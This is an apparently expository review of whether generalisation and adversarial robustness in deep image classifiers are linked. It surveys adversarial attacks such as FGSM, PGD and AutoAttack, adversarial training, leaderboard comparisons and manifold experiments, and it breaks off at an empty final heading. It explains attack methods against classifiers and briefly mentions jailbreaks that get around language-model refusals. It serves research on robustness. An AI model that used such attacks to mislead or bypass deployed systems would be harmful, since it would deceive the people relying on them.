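# Generalisation and adversarial robustness in deep networks: whether one explains the other

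## What generalisation and adversarial robustness measure

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to perform well on data that played no part in its training. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has slightly altered the input to cause an error. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of adjustable numbers (the weights), generalise well in image classification and many other tasks. But after standard training, which uses only unaltered data, they have almost no adversarial robustness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a typical case in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The network was a WideResNet-28-10, a widely used design, and the images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.78% of unaltered test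 images correctly, but 0% when an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Researchers disagree about whether these two facts are related, and part of the disagreement comes from the measures they use.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported and named adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. The term now covers any input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model errs while the true label stays the same.

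Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, but accuracy was still 51%. The adversarial examples did not depend on one network's particular fit to its training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and enlarged the changes to 0.1. Examples made for a network trained on one half then fooled a network trained on the other half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

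Szegedy et al. also asked how a network that generalises well can be confused by inputs that look just like ordinary ones. They suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. If so, test accuracy gives no information about adversarial inputs. They added that they did not know how often such inputs occur.

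*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simpler account, in which deep networks are fragile because they behave in a fairly linear way. A linear unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every input value shifts by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the output rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Doubling the number of pixels therefore doubles the effect, even though no single pixel changes by more than before. On this view, fragility requires neither strange nonlinearity nor overfitting.

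The account also led to an attack that needs little computation, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the loss (the score of how wrong the output is) responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed such examples into training, the error on unaltered test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network trained this way misclassified only 17.9% of the altered ones. In this first result of its kind, generalisation and robustness improved together, although the drop in error on unaltered digits amounts to only about ten of the 10,000 in MNIST's test set.

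### Two meanings of generalisation

A model's expected risk is its average loss over the data distribution, and its empirical risk is its average loss over the training examples. The generalisation gap is expected risk minus empirical risk. Researchers estimate expected risk on a test set, and often count errors instead of losses. Clean error is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model misclassifies, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly.

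"Generalises well" may mean high test accuracy or a small gap between training and test performance, and the literature often conflates the two. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) call generalisation good when expected risk is low "and hence" the gap is small. Low expected risk does imply a small gap, because losses are never negative and so the gap cannot exceed the expected risk. A small gap does not imply low expected risk, however, since a model that does equally badly on training data and new data has no gap.

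The definition of generalisation changes how to interpret the figures that Szegedy and colleagues published. One of their linear classifiers, trained with an extreme penalty on large weights, had a training error of 21.2% and a test error of 20%. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units had a training error of 0% and a test error of 1.54%. To bring accuracy on the training images to zero, they had to change pixels by 0.14 on average for the linear classifier but by only 0.065 for the network, so the linear classifier was more robust. In this pair, robustness and generalisation go together if generalisation means a small gap between training and test error, but they conflict if it means high test accuracy.

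A third quantity, the robust generalisation gap, is the difference between training and test performance when both are measured under attack. According to *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), experimenters have found substantial gaps even in networks trained to resist attacks. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a related effect, robust overfitting, in which further training against attacks keeps improving performance on attacked training images but worsens it on attacked test images.

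### Budgets, attacks and robust accuracy

Any statement about robustness must specify how much an attacker may change the input. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and the size of a change is measured by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, uses budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Researchers choose these budgets so that no allowed change should alter an image's true label. The norms are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

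Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers attack the model and count the survivors. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step in small moves:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

Here θ denotes the weights, y the true label, L the loss and α the step size. Π moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

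An attack can prove that a model fails on an image, but not that it is robust there, since a better attack might succeed. The share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification methods give a lower bound, often a very loose one, by proving that no allowed change to an image can alter the prediction.

The upper bound can be loose too. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published defence with 93.52% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 89.48% under a PGD attack using this loss, but 0.00% under a PGD attack using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs.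 A comparison that used only the first attack would have wrongly counted this network as evidence that one model can be both very accurate and very robust.

AutoAttack runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses, one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that uses random search without gradients. An image counts against robust accuracy if any of the four succeeds. For all but one of 49 defended networks from published papers, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Older claims about accuracy and robustness that rely on weaker attacks may therefore be based on inflated robust accuracy.

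### Training against attacks

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its standard form, as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the change δ that increases the current network's loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the attacked images. Recipes differ in how many clean images they keep. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight, while the objective above contains only attacked images. This choice affects accuracy on clean images, which adversarial training often lowers.

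### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the failures under attack into two groups. Some inputs are wrong before anyone touches them. Others are right when clean, but lie so close to the line where the predicted class changes that an allowed perturbation carries them across. The share of inputs in this second group is the boundary error, so

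robust error = clean error + boundary error

Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 500 of those are still classified correctly under attack. Clean accuracy is 95% and robust accuracy is 50%. The robust error of 50% consists of a clean error of 5% and a boundary error of 45%. Some researchers prefer to report the attack's success rate on images the model originally classified correctly, which here is 450 out of 950, or 47.4%.

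These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The table compares the invented model with the top three entries on the 2021 CIFAR-10 leaderboard of Croce and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Attack success on correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95.00% | 50.00% | 45.00% | 47.4% |
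| Leaderboard, first | 92.23% | 66.58% | 25.65% | 27.8% |
| Leaderboard, second | 91.10% | 65.88% | 25.22% | 27.7% |
| Leaderboard, third | 88.50% | 64.64% | 23.86% | 27.0% |

The first entry has the highest robust accuracy of the three leaders, but also the highest boundary error and the highest attack success rate on correctly classified images. Clean and robust accuracy can also rank models differently, and with much larger gaps. Among the defences that Croce and Hein tested, one had 92.82% clean and 26.93% robust accuracy, and another had 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy.

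These measures are partly related by arithmetic. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged. If boundary error is fixed, each extra point of clean accuracy adds a point of robust accuracy. But higher clean accuracy also leaves more room for boundary error, because an attack can only cause new errors on images the model classified correctly. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a boundary error of zero, and Zhang and colleagues construct a two-class example in which it is wrong half the time. Measuring attack success only on correctly classified images removes most of this effect, though a more accurate model probably has more hard, borderline images among those it gets right.

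### Five candidate answers

If robustness produces generalisation, training against attacks should raise accuracy on clean test data when the architecture and training images are held fixed. The gain should also be larger than that from other forms of regularisation (measures against overfitting). The early MNIST result is an observation of this kind, on an easy task.

If generalisation produces robustness, raising test accuracy without using attacks, for example by training on more data, should make the network harder to fool. This would help very little, however, if adversarial inputs lie in small regions too improbable for any test set to reach, as has been suggested.

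Generalisation and adversarial robustness may also share a common cause. Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer in a network, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change, and proposed penalising these bounds in the hope of better generalisation. A small enough constant would also rule out adversarial examples. Other researchers have proposed flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the weights change slightly. To support such a claim, an experimenter would have to change the supposed cause and observe changes in both generalisation and robustness. The correlation between accuracy and robustness should then weaken or disappear among networks with the same value of the cause.

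Those who think generalisation and adversarial robustness compete expect that, past some point, every gain in one reduces the other, even with plentiful data and the best known training methods. A method that kept improving robustness without reducing accuracy, up to the highest accuracy anyone can reach, would count against this view. A single model that beats another on both measures does not refute it, because the beaten model may have been poor.

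Finally, the two may be largely independent, in which case large changes in one should have little effect on the other. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) take a position close to this for ordinary adversarial examples in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Some earlier studies had found a conflict, while others had found that better generalisation helps robustness. Stutz, Hein and Schiele object that these studies compared networks with different architectures and training methods, so the differences might come from those choices.

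That objection applies to correlations in general. A positive correlation between clean and robust accuracy fits the first three answers equally well. It is even compatible with competition. If better architectures raise both accuracies, the two can rise together across architectures even though each architecture still forces a choice between them. The three leaderboard entries show how a correlation can mislead. Their clean and robust accuracies fall together from first to third, but the first two networks had extra training data and the third did not, and Croce and colleagues note that extra data gives a clear advantage on both measures.

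## Comparisons of accuracy and robustness across trained models

The simplest way to look for a link between accuracy and robustness is to measure both in existing networks and see whether they rise together. Researchers have done this with as few as eight networks and as many as 9,360. Some found a strong positive correlation, some a negative one, and some hardly any. Much of the disagreement comes from which networks they pooled, especially whether they mixed networks trained normally with networks trained adversarially.

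### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made an influential early case that gains in accuracy reduce robustness. They tested 18 well-known ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012, 56.9% accuracy) to NASNet (2017, 82.7%). They used the same 1,000 images for every network, excluding those it misclassified. For each remaining image, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a randomly chosen wrong class. The searches almost always succeeded, so they measured robustness by the size of the change.

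They found that this minimum change shrinks roughly in line with the logarithm of the test error:

D = (2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2) × 10⁻²

Here D is the largest change to any pixel value. Halving a network's error lowers D by 0.029 · ln 2, or about 0.02. The formula gives a D of about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet. Su and colleagues found the same downward slope with the L2 norm and with CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on the distance to a misclassification without running an attack.

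One proposed explanation is that accurate networks have to be more sensitive. A network that separates many breeds of dog is more accurate than one that cannot, but a smaller change may then push an image from one breed to the next. This explains the results only partly, because more accurate networks were also more sensitive when the target was the class the network considered least likely, which usually had little to do with the true class.

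The formula is based on six of the 18 networks: AlexNet, two VGG networks, ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. Su and colleagues chose them because they lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network in the collection is both more accurate and more robust than any of them. A curve through such networks has to slope downward, because a network that was both less accurate and less robust than another would not be on the frontier. The downward slope is therefore not evidence that accuracy and robustness conflict, although its steepness is still informative.

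The networks off the frontier do not fit a simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness. MobileNet-0.50-160 had an accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, but it was one of the most vulnerable networks in the collection, while AlexNet was the most robust.

Without AlexNet and the VGG networks, the fit has only three points left, each from a different design family, with accuracies between 77.8% and 82.7%. Within families, the relation is even slightly positive. Deeper ResNets, Inception networks and DenseNets took slightly larger changes in the L∞ norm to fool than shallower ones of the same family, and depth also tends to raise accuracy, from 75.6% in the 50-layer ResNet to 77.8% in the 152-layer one. Su and colleagues concluded that a network's family matters more for robustness than its size does.

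The L2 result has another weakness. To compare networks with different input sizes, Su and colleagues divided each L2 distance by the number of pixels. But if every pixel changes by the same amount, the L2 distance grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so dividing by the full number makes networks with larger inputs look less robust than they are.

### Comparisons with the opposite result

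The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a comparison of eight ImageNet networks under three attacks, in which the more accurate networks were generally also more robust. Su and colleagues found the opposite, but their trend depends on older networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. The comparison in the survey also included these three, so leaving out old networks cannot fully explain the difference. The way each group measured robustness probably matters too.

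*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) also found a positive relation, in a much larger comparison of 9,360 networks produced by an automated architecture search. Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack, correlated strongly with clean accuracy but only weakly with the number of trainable weights. Each network was trained for just ten epochs (passes through the training data), so the collection probably contains many poor networks that do badly on both clean and attacked images. High clean accuracy did not guarantee robustness, since accuracy under attack varied over a range of 22 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.6, among networks with more than 85% clean accuracy. FGSM is a weak attack, so these figures probably overstate robustness.

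### The same architectures under two kinds of training

Published networks differ in architecture, training method, data and date all at once. Two projects removed most of these differences by using NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of image classifiers that differ only in one repeated building block. The block has six connections, and each has one of five options, such as a 3×3 convolution, average pooling or no operation. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible designs, or 6,466 when equivalent designs are counted once.

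Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 designs after standard training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, then trained the same designs adversarially with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and published the results as NAS-RobBench-201. Training each design three times on each of three image datasets took about 107,000 GPU hours.

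Wu and colleagues compared the two sets of results on CIFAR-10 using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if two measures rank the networks in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. All attacks in the table use a budget of 8/255.

| First measure | Second measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | PGD accuracy, adversarial training | 0.985 |
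| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | FGSM accuracy, adversarial training | 0.989 |
| Clean accuracy, standard training | PGD accuracy, standard training | 0.322 |
| Clean accuracy, standard training | FGSM accuracy, standard training | 0.891 |
| Clean accuracy, standard training | PGD accuracy, adversarial training | 0.970 |
| PGD accuracy, standard training | PGD accuracy, adversarial training | 0.382 |

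The correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD is almost perfect after adversarial training but only 0.322 after standard training, probably in part because networks have almost no robustness after standard training. For example, the WideResNet of Salvatore and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 0% at this budget. If most of the 6,466 networks score close to zero, their ranking depends on a few images. The FGSM results support this explanation. FGSM leaves more images correctly classified, and the correlation for the same networks at the same budget is 0.891.

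But scores near zero are unlikely to be the full explanation, because Jung and colleagues also used a budget of 1/255, at which many networks keep some robustness. An automated search for the highest clean accuracy found designs that averaged 94.65% on clean images but only 18.74% under APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD. The best design in the catalogue reached 54.02% under the same attack. Its clean accuracy could be anything from 54.02% upward, so it may be a mediocre classifier that happens to be insensitive to small changes. When the search looked for high FGSM accuracy instead, it found designs with 93.86% clean accuracy, about 0.8 points lower, and 23.18% accuracy under APGD, about 4.4 points higher.

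Architecture also affects robustness independently of size. Jung and colleagues compared 408 designs with the same number of weights and averaged each design's accuracy over all attacks and budgets. The averages ranged from about 20% to about 40%.

After adversarial training, the conflict between clean and PGD accuracy almost disappears among the best designs. A search for high clean accuracy led to networks with 79.6% clean accuracy and 47.8% under PGD, while a search for high PGD accuracy led to 79.4% and 48.1%. Wu and colleagues note that the clean and robust rankings agree well among the weaker designs and less well among the best. The figure of 0.985 is therefore high largely because the designs in the catalogue vary widely in quality, and a design that learns badly will do badly on every test.

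Perhaps the most informative correlation is the 0.970 between a design's accuracy after standard training and its robustness after adversarial training. Robustness after standard training is a much weaker predictor of robustness after adversarial training, with a correlation of 0.382. A common cause would explain this well, namely that some designs learn better than others, whether the training images are clean or attacked. This explanation does not require accuracy to produce robustness, which is consistent with accurate networks having very little robustness until they are trained for it.

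### The cost in clean accuracy

A high correlation among adversarially trained networks does not show what the same networks would have achieved with standard training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four rankings of the RobustBench leaderboard with "vanilla" networks, which had standard training. He subtracted the vanilla network's clean accuracy from that of each adversarially trained model. His reference points included the best published classifier, the median classifier and a network of the same architecture.

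Only the comparison with the same architecture comes close to isolating the effect of training. For 94 models, Bunzel could not find a published accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related architecture instead. The last two columns of the table cover only the 90 models with an exact match.

| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy, all models | Mean clean accuracy, ten most robust | Exact matches | Mean gap to exact match |
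|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 93.65% | 41 | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 93.80% | 9 | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 74.87% | 10 | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 77.94% | 30 | −8.52 points |

The gap is the largest of the four on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten. Individual models also vary widely. On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, the exact matches range from 2.18 to 15.76 points below the standard network.

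In every row, the ten most robust models have a higher average clean accuracy than the whole group. Among adversarially trained models, the more robust ones therefore tend to be more accurate on clean data, even though nearly all of these models are less accurate than their counterparts with standard training. Better architectures, more data and newer training recipes may explain much of this tendency, since the leaderboard controls for none of them.

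A few models scored slightly higher on clean images than their reference networks, by at most 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget and 0.39 points on ImageNet. These results are not strong evidence that a model can gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, these models were compared with a related architecture, not the same one. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately took his reference accuracies from an older training recipe, although a better one was available for some networks.

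The averages in *VanillaBench* have other limits. It is a preprint by a single author, who collected the reference accuracies from papers and public code and did not train the standard networks himself, so every gap partly reflects differences in training recipe. About a quarter of the CIFAR models had extra training data, which raises clean accuracy and so probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give a mean of 87.49%. The table values are safer to use because they are consistent with one another and with the individual models that Bunzel describes.

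### Progress on the leaderboard

The newest models that Bunzel found on RobustBench date from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation limit of 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is almost nine points higher than the 2021 leader's, and its clean accuracy is more than one point higher. Weak testing is less likely to explain the gain because Croce and colleagues supplement AutoAttack on the leaderboard with attacks that outside researchers adapt to particular defences.

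Bunzel lists these leaders for the other rankings:

- On CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget, the top model has 95.51% clean and 87.28% robust accuracy.
- On CIFAR-100, it has 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy.
- On ImageNet, it has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy.

All four leading models use MeanSparse, a modification that its developers apply to a network after training.

Accuracy and robustness have both improved since 2021, but this does not settle whether they eventually conflict. The best standard classifier on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.50% clean accuracy, 5.9 points above the most robust model, and the gap on ImageNet is 12.2 points. These gaps also reflect differences in architecture and data. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, has the highest clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 L∞ ranking, 4.27 points below the best standard classifier.

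### How the correlation reverses

Clean and robust accuracy can be positively correlated among networks with standard training and among those with adversarial training, but negatively correlated when the two groups are pooled, an example of Simpson's paradox. This can happen because a better architecture raises both accuracies, while adversarial training greatly raises robust accuracy and somewhat lowers clean accuracy.

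Suppose a researcher trains three architectures in two ways and attacks all six networks with the same small budget. The numbers are invented.

| Architecture | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Standard | 90% | 4% |
| Medium | Standard | 92% | 6% |
| Large | Standard | 94% | 8% |
| Small | Adversarial | 78% | 40% |
| Medium | Adversarial | 81% | 44% |
| Large | Adversarial | 84% | 48% |

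Among the three standard networks, robust accuracy rises by one point for each point of clean accuracy, so the Pearson correlation is 1. It is also 1 among the three adversarially trained networks, but −0.88 across all six. The positive correlations describe how the two accuracies vary when the architecture changes but the training method doesn't. The negative correlation mostly reflects the change of training method.

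The pooled correlation also depends on which networks a researcher collects. It will be positive for a leaderboard of robust models, which contains only the lower half of this table, and negative for a collection that includes both halves.

The NAS-Bench-201 results show the same pattern in real networks. Within each training method, designs with higher clean accuracy tend to be more accurate under attack, but adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than standard ones. The best clean accuracy in the catalogue after standard training is 94.68%, while the most robust design after adversarial training has 79.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% under PGD at 8/255. Some of the loss in clean accuracy may come from shorter training, since the adversarially trained networks had 50 epochs and the standard ones had 200.

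The reversal also depends on the attack. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, tested 127 ImageNet classifiers on images that carry an adversarial patch, a visible square of altered pixels. This attack differs from the small changes used in adversarial training because a patch may alter a few pixels by any amount. They had made the patches to fool three other networks, so the results measure robustness only approximately.

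Pintor and colleagues report individual figures for several groups of three models. The averages below are calculated from them.

| Group | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy with patches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 23.6 points |
| Adversarial training | 60.0% | 45.5% | 14.5 points |
| Much more training data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 12.6 points |

Within each group, the model with the lowest clean accuracy also had the lowest accuracy with patches. The adversarially trained models lost fewer points to the patches than the standard ones, but they started so much lower that they ended slightly behind. The models trained on much more data had the highest accuracy both with and without patches. Each group has only three models, which also differ in architecture, so the averages are not reliable estimates of what each kind of training does.

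Across all 127 models, accuracy with random patches rose almost linearly with clean accuracy. The relation was looser for adversarial patches, partly because adversarially trained models did better against them than expected from their clean accuracy. Pintor and colleagues point out that this advantage was much smaller than the one these models have against the attacks they were trained on.

### Human-like vision and robustness

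Clean accuracy on one test set is a narrow measure of how well a model sees. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether models that resemble human or animal vision more closely are also more robust. They took 118 ImageNet models and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library for comparing artificial networks with biological vision. The benchmarks fall into three groups:

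- Neural benchmarks compare activity inside a model with recordings from the visual cortex of primates.
- Behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with those of people.
- Engineering benchmarks measure performance on tasks such as recognising objects in distorted or unfamiliar images.

Hoak and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They chose values far below the usual leaderboard budgets because no correlation can appear when nearly every model scores zero.

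Average scores predicted robust accuracy only weakly. The neural average explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy between models. The behavioural average explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and had no statistically significant relation at the larger ones. The engineering average, which is closest to generalisation in the ordinary sense, explained up to 27%, but its relation was not significant at 1/255. Performance on unfamiliar images therefore leaves most of the differences in robustness unexplained.

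Some individual benchmarks correlated much more strongly with robust accuracy. The strongest included tests in which an object's shape suggests one class and its surface texture another, scored by how often the model goes by shape. Benchmarks based on the responses of early visual areas to textures also correlated strongly with robust accuracy, but many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with it at the two larger budgets. With 106 benchmarks and three budgets, some high correlations would appear by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation because several of the best predictors concern texture and shape. The models also differ in training method, so a benchmark may predict robustness simply because it picks out models trained in a particular way.

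### Capability and robustness in language models

For language models, researchers usually compare robustness with size or general capability (performance across many different tests) instead of clean accuracy. A model is robust if it still does its task, or follows its rules, when someone has worded the input to make it fail.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) compared models whose sizes span about three orders of magnitude. Larger models were not consistently more robust unless they were trained adversarially. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to improve, though they used more computation. Similarly, image classifiers with a good architecture have little robustness after standard training but gain more from adversarial training.

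Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined each model's results on common capability tests into a single score and correlated it with results on safety benchmarks. More capable models tended to do better on fixed collections of adversarially written text. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, did not follow capability in the same way. A model can pass the adversarial text tests by understanding confusing sentences correctly, which is close to ordinary competence, while its resistance to jailbreaks depends heavily on how its developers trained it to refuse.

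## Experiments that improve generalisation and measure robustness

To test whether better generalisation makes a network more robust, an experimenter can change one thing that improves generalisation, train without adversarial examples, and then attack the trained network. Comparisons of existing networks cannot show this, because the networks differ in too many other ways. The simplest change is to add training data. Other options are to alter the training images at random (data augmentation), train for much longer, or use sharpness-aware training, which favours weights around which the loss is flat.

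### Training sets of different sizes

Stutz and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed and varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, training five networks for each training set size. They attacked every network with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) used four datasets. Three were existing collections: EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the networks sorted into male and female). They made the fourth, FONTS, themselves. *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* describes how they took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and gave each letter in each font 112 random combinations of shift, shear, scaling and rotation, which produced 1.12 million images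 of 28×28 pixels.

Stutz and colleagues created FONTS to have a dataset with a known data manifold, the low-dimensional set on or near which natural inputs are assumed to lie. The letter, the font and six numbers describing the transformation determine all 784 pixel values of a FONTS image. For the other datasets the manifold is unknown, so they approximated it with generative models, one for each class. In each model, an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. A third network learns to distinguish the decoder's images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic output.

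### Attacks on and off the manifold

An ordinary attack may change the pixels in any way that stays within the budget. An on-manifold attack changes the latent code instead:

max over ζ with ‖ζ‖ ≤ η of L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y )

Here z is the code of the original image, dec the decoder, f the classifier and y the true label, while η limits the size of ζ, the change to the code. The decoder generates every example the attack finds, so each should look like another natural image of the same class. On FONTS, the on-manifold examples were letters slanted, turned or resized a little more than the originals. The ordinary adversarial examples looked like letters with noise on top.

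Stutz and colleagues tested whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold by measuring their distance from it. On FONTS, they searched for the latent code whose image was closest to each adversarial example. That image was usually very close to the original test image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. On the other datasets, they approximated the manifold around each example by the flat space spanned by its 50 nearest neighbours. Ordinary adversarial examples again lay clearly farther from this approximate manifold than test images did.

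They also give a short mathematical argument for the right angle. Suppose a network generalises so well that its loss has the same low value everywhere on the manifold near an image x. A small step along the manifold in any direction v then leaves the loss unchanged, so

v · ∇L(x) = 0

Since this holds for every direction v along the manifold, the gradient, which the attack follows, must be perpendicular to the manifold. But the argument does not limit the gradient's length, and a long gradient means a small perturbation can do much harm.

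A classifier can label every natural input correctly and still be fragile in this way. Suppose that each input is a pair of numbers, that the second is 0 in every natural input, and that the label depends only on whether the first is positive or negative. A linear classifier with weights 1 and 10 classifies every natural input correctly. Yet a shift of length 0.1, almost all of it in the second number, changes the class of the input (1, 0), while a shift along the manifold would need a length of 1. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the second weight has no effect on the classifier's output when the second number is always 0. Theorists have since studied more realistic networks with data on low-dimensional subspaces.

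### What more data changed

With more training images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks stayed roughly constant. Networks trained with data augmentation showed the same pattern. Only adversarial training on ordinary adversarial examples clearly lowered the success rate of ordinary attacks.

Stutz and colleagues also trained networks with on-manifold adversarial examples. This reduced test error, as one would expect if these examples are natural-looking images that the network misclassifies, but it did not make the networks robust to ordinary attacks.

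They concluded that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, and that ordinary robustness is independent of it. The first conclusion is nearly true by definition. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the data source could have produced, so misclassifying it is an ordinary test error on an image that happens not to be in the test set. The experiment mainly confirms that the attack finds such errors. Only the second conclusion bears on whether generalisation produces robustness, and it depends more on how they measured success.

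Their success rate counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so it can be "independent" of training set size even while robust accuracy rises. If attacks succeed on 80% of correctly classified images whatever the size of the training set, a network with 40% test error has a robust accuracy of 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, and one with 5% test error has 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. This increase comes from higher clean accuracy, and the network is no better at resisting attacks. The extra borderline images that a better network classifies correctly could also hide a small real gain in robustness.

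A budget of 0.3 may also be too large to reveal differences in robustness. This problem is clearest in the experiment Stutz and colleagues repeated on networks with four fully connected hidden layers of 128 units. Without ordinary adversarial training, attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of images at every level of test error. Stutz and colleagues present this as an especially clear case of independence, but a smaller budget might have shown that some of the networks were more robust than others.

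Their other checks are more convincing because the attacks failed more often. With two attacks that limit or penalise the L2 length of the perturbation, the success of ordinary attacks still stayed roughly constant as test error varied. They also tried transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples from a separate network trained on 10,000 images. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, success rates could then fall from 80% or higher to 10% or lower. The transfer results varied a great deal, and they claim independence under these attacks only for FONTS and EMNIST.

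The learned manifolds for Fashion-MNIST and CelebA are also approximate. The decoder's images differ visibly from real ones, so some attacks counted as on-manifold probably leave the true manifold. This weakens the evidence from those two datasets, but not from FONTS, where the manifold is exact and the pattern is the same.

It is less clear whether the result extends to large collections of photographs, because FONTS, EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST contain tiny greyscale images, and 40,000 images is a small training set by current standards. More data may also help against some attacks, such as the visible patches of Pintor and colleagues, but do little against small perturbations designed for the network being attacked.

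### Later work on the manifold account

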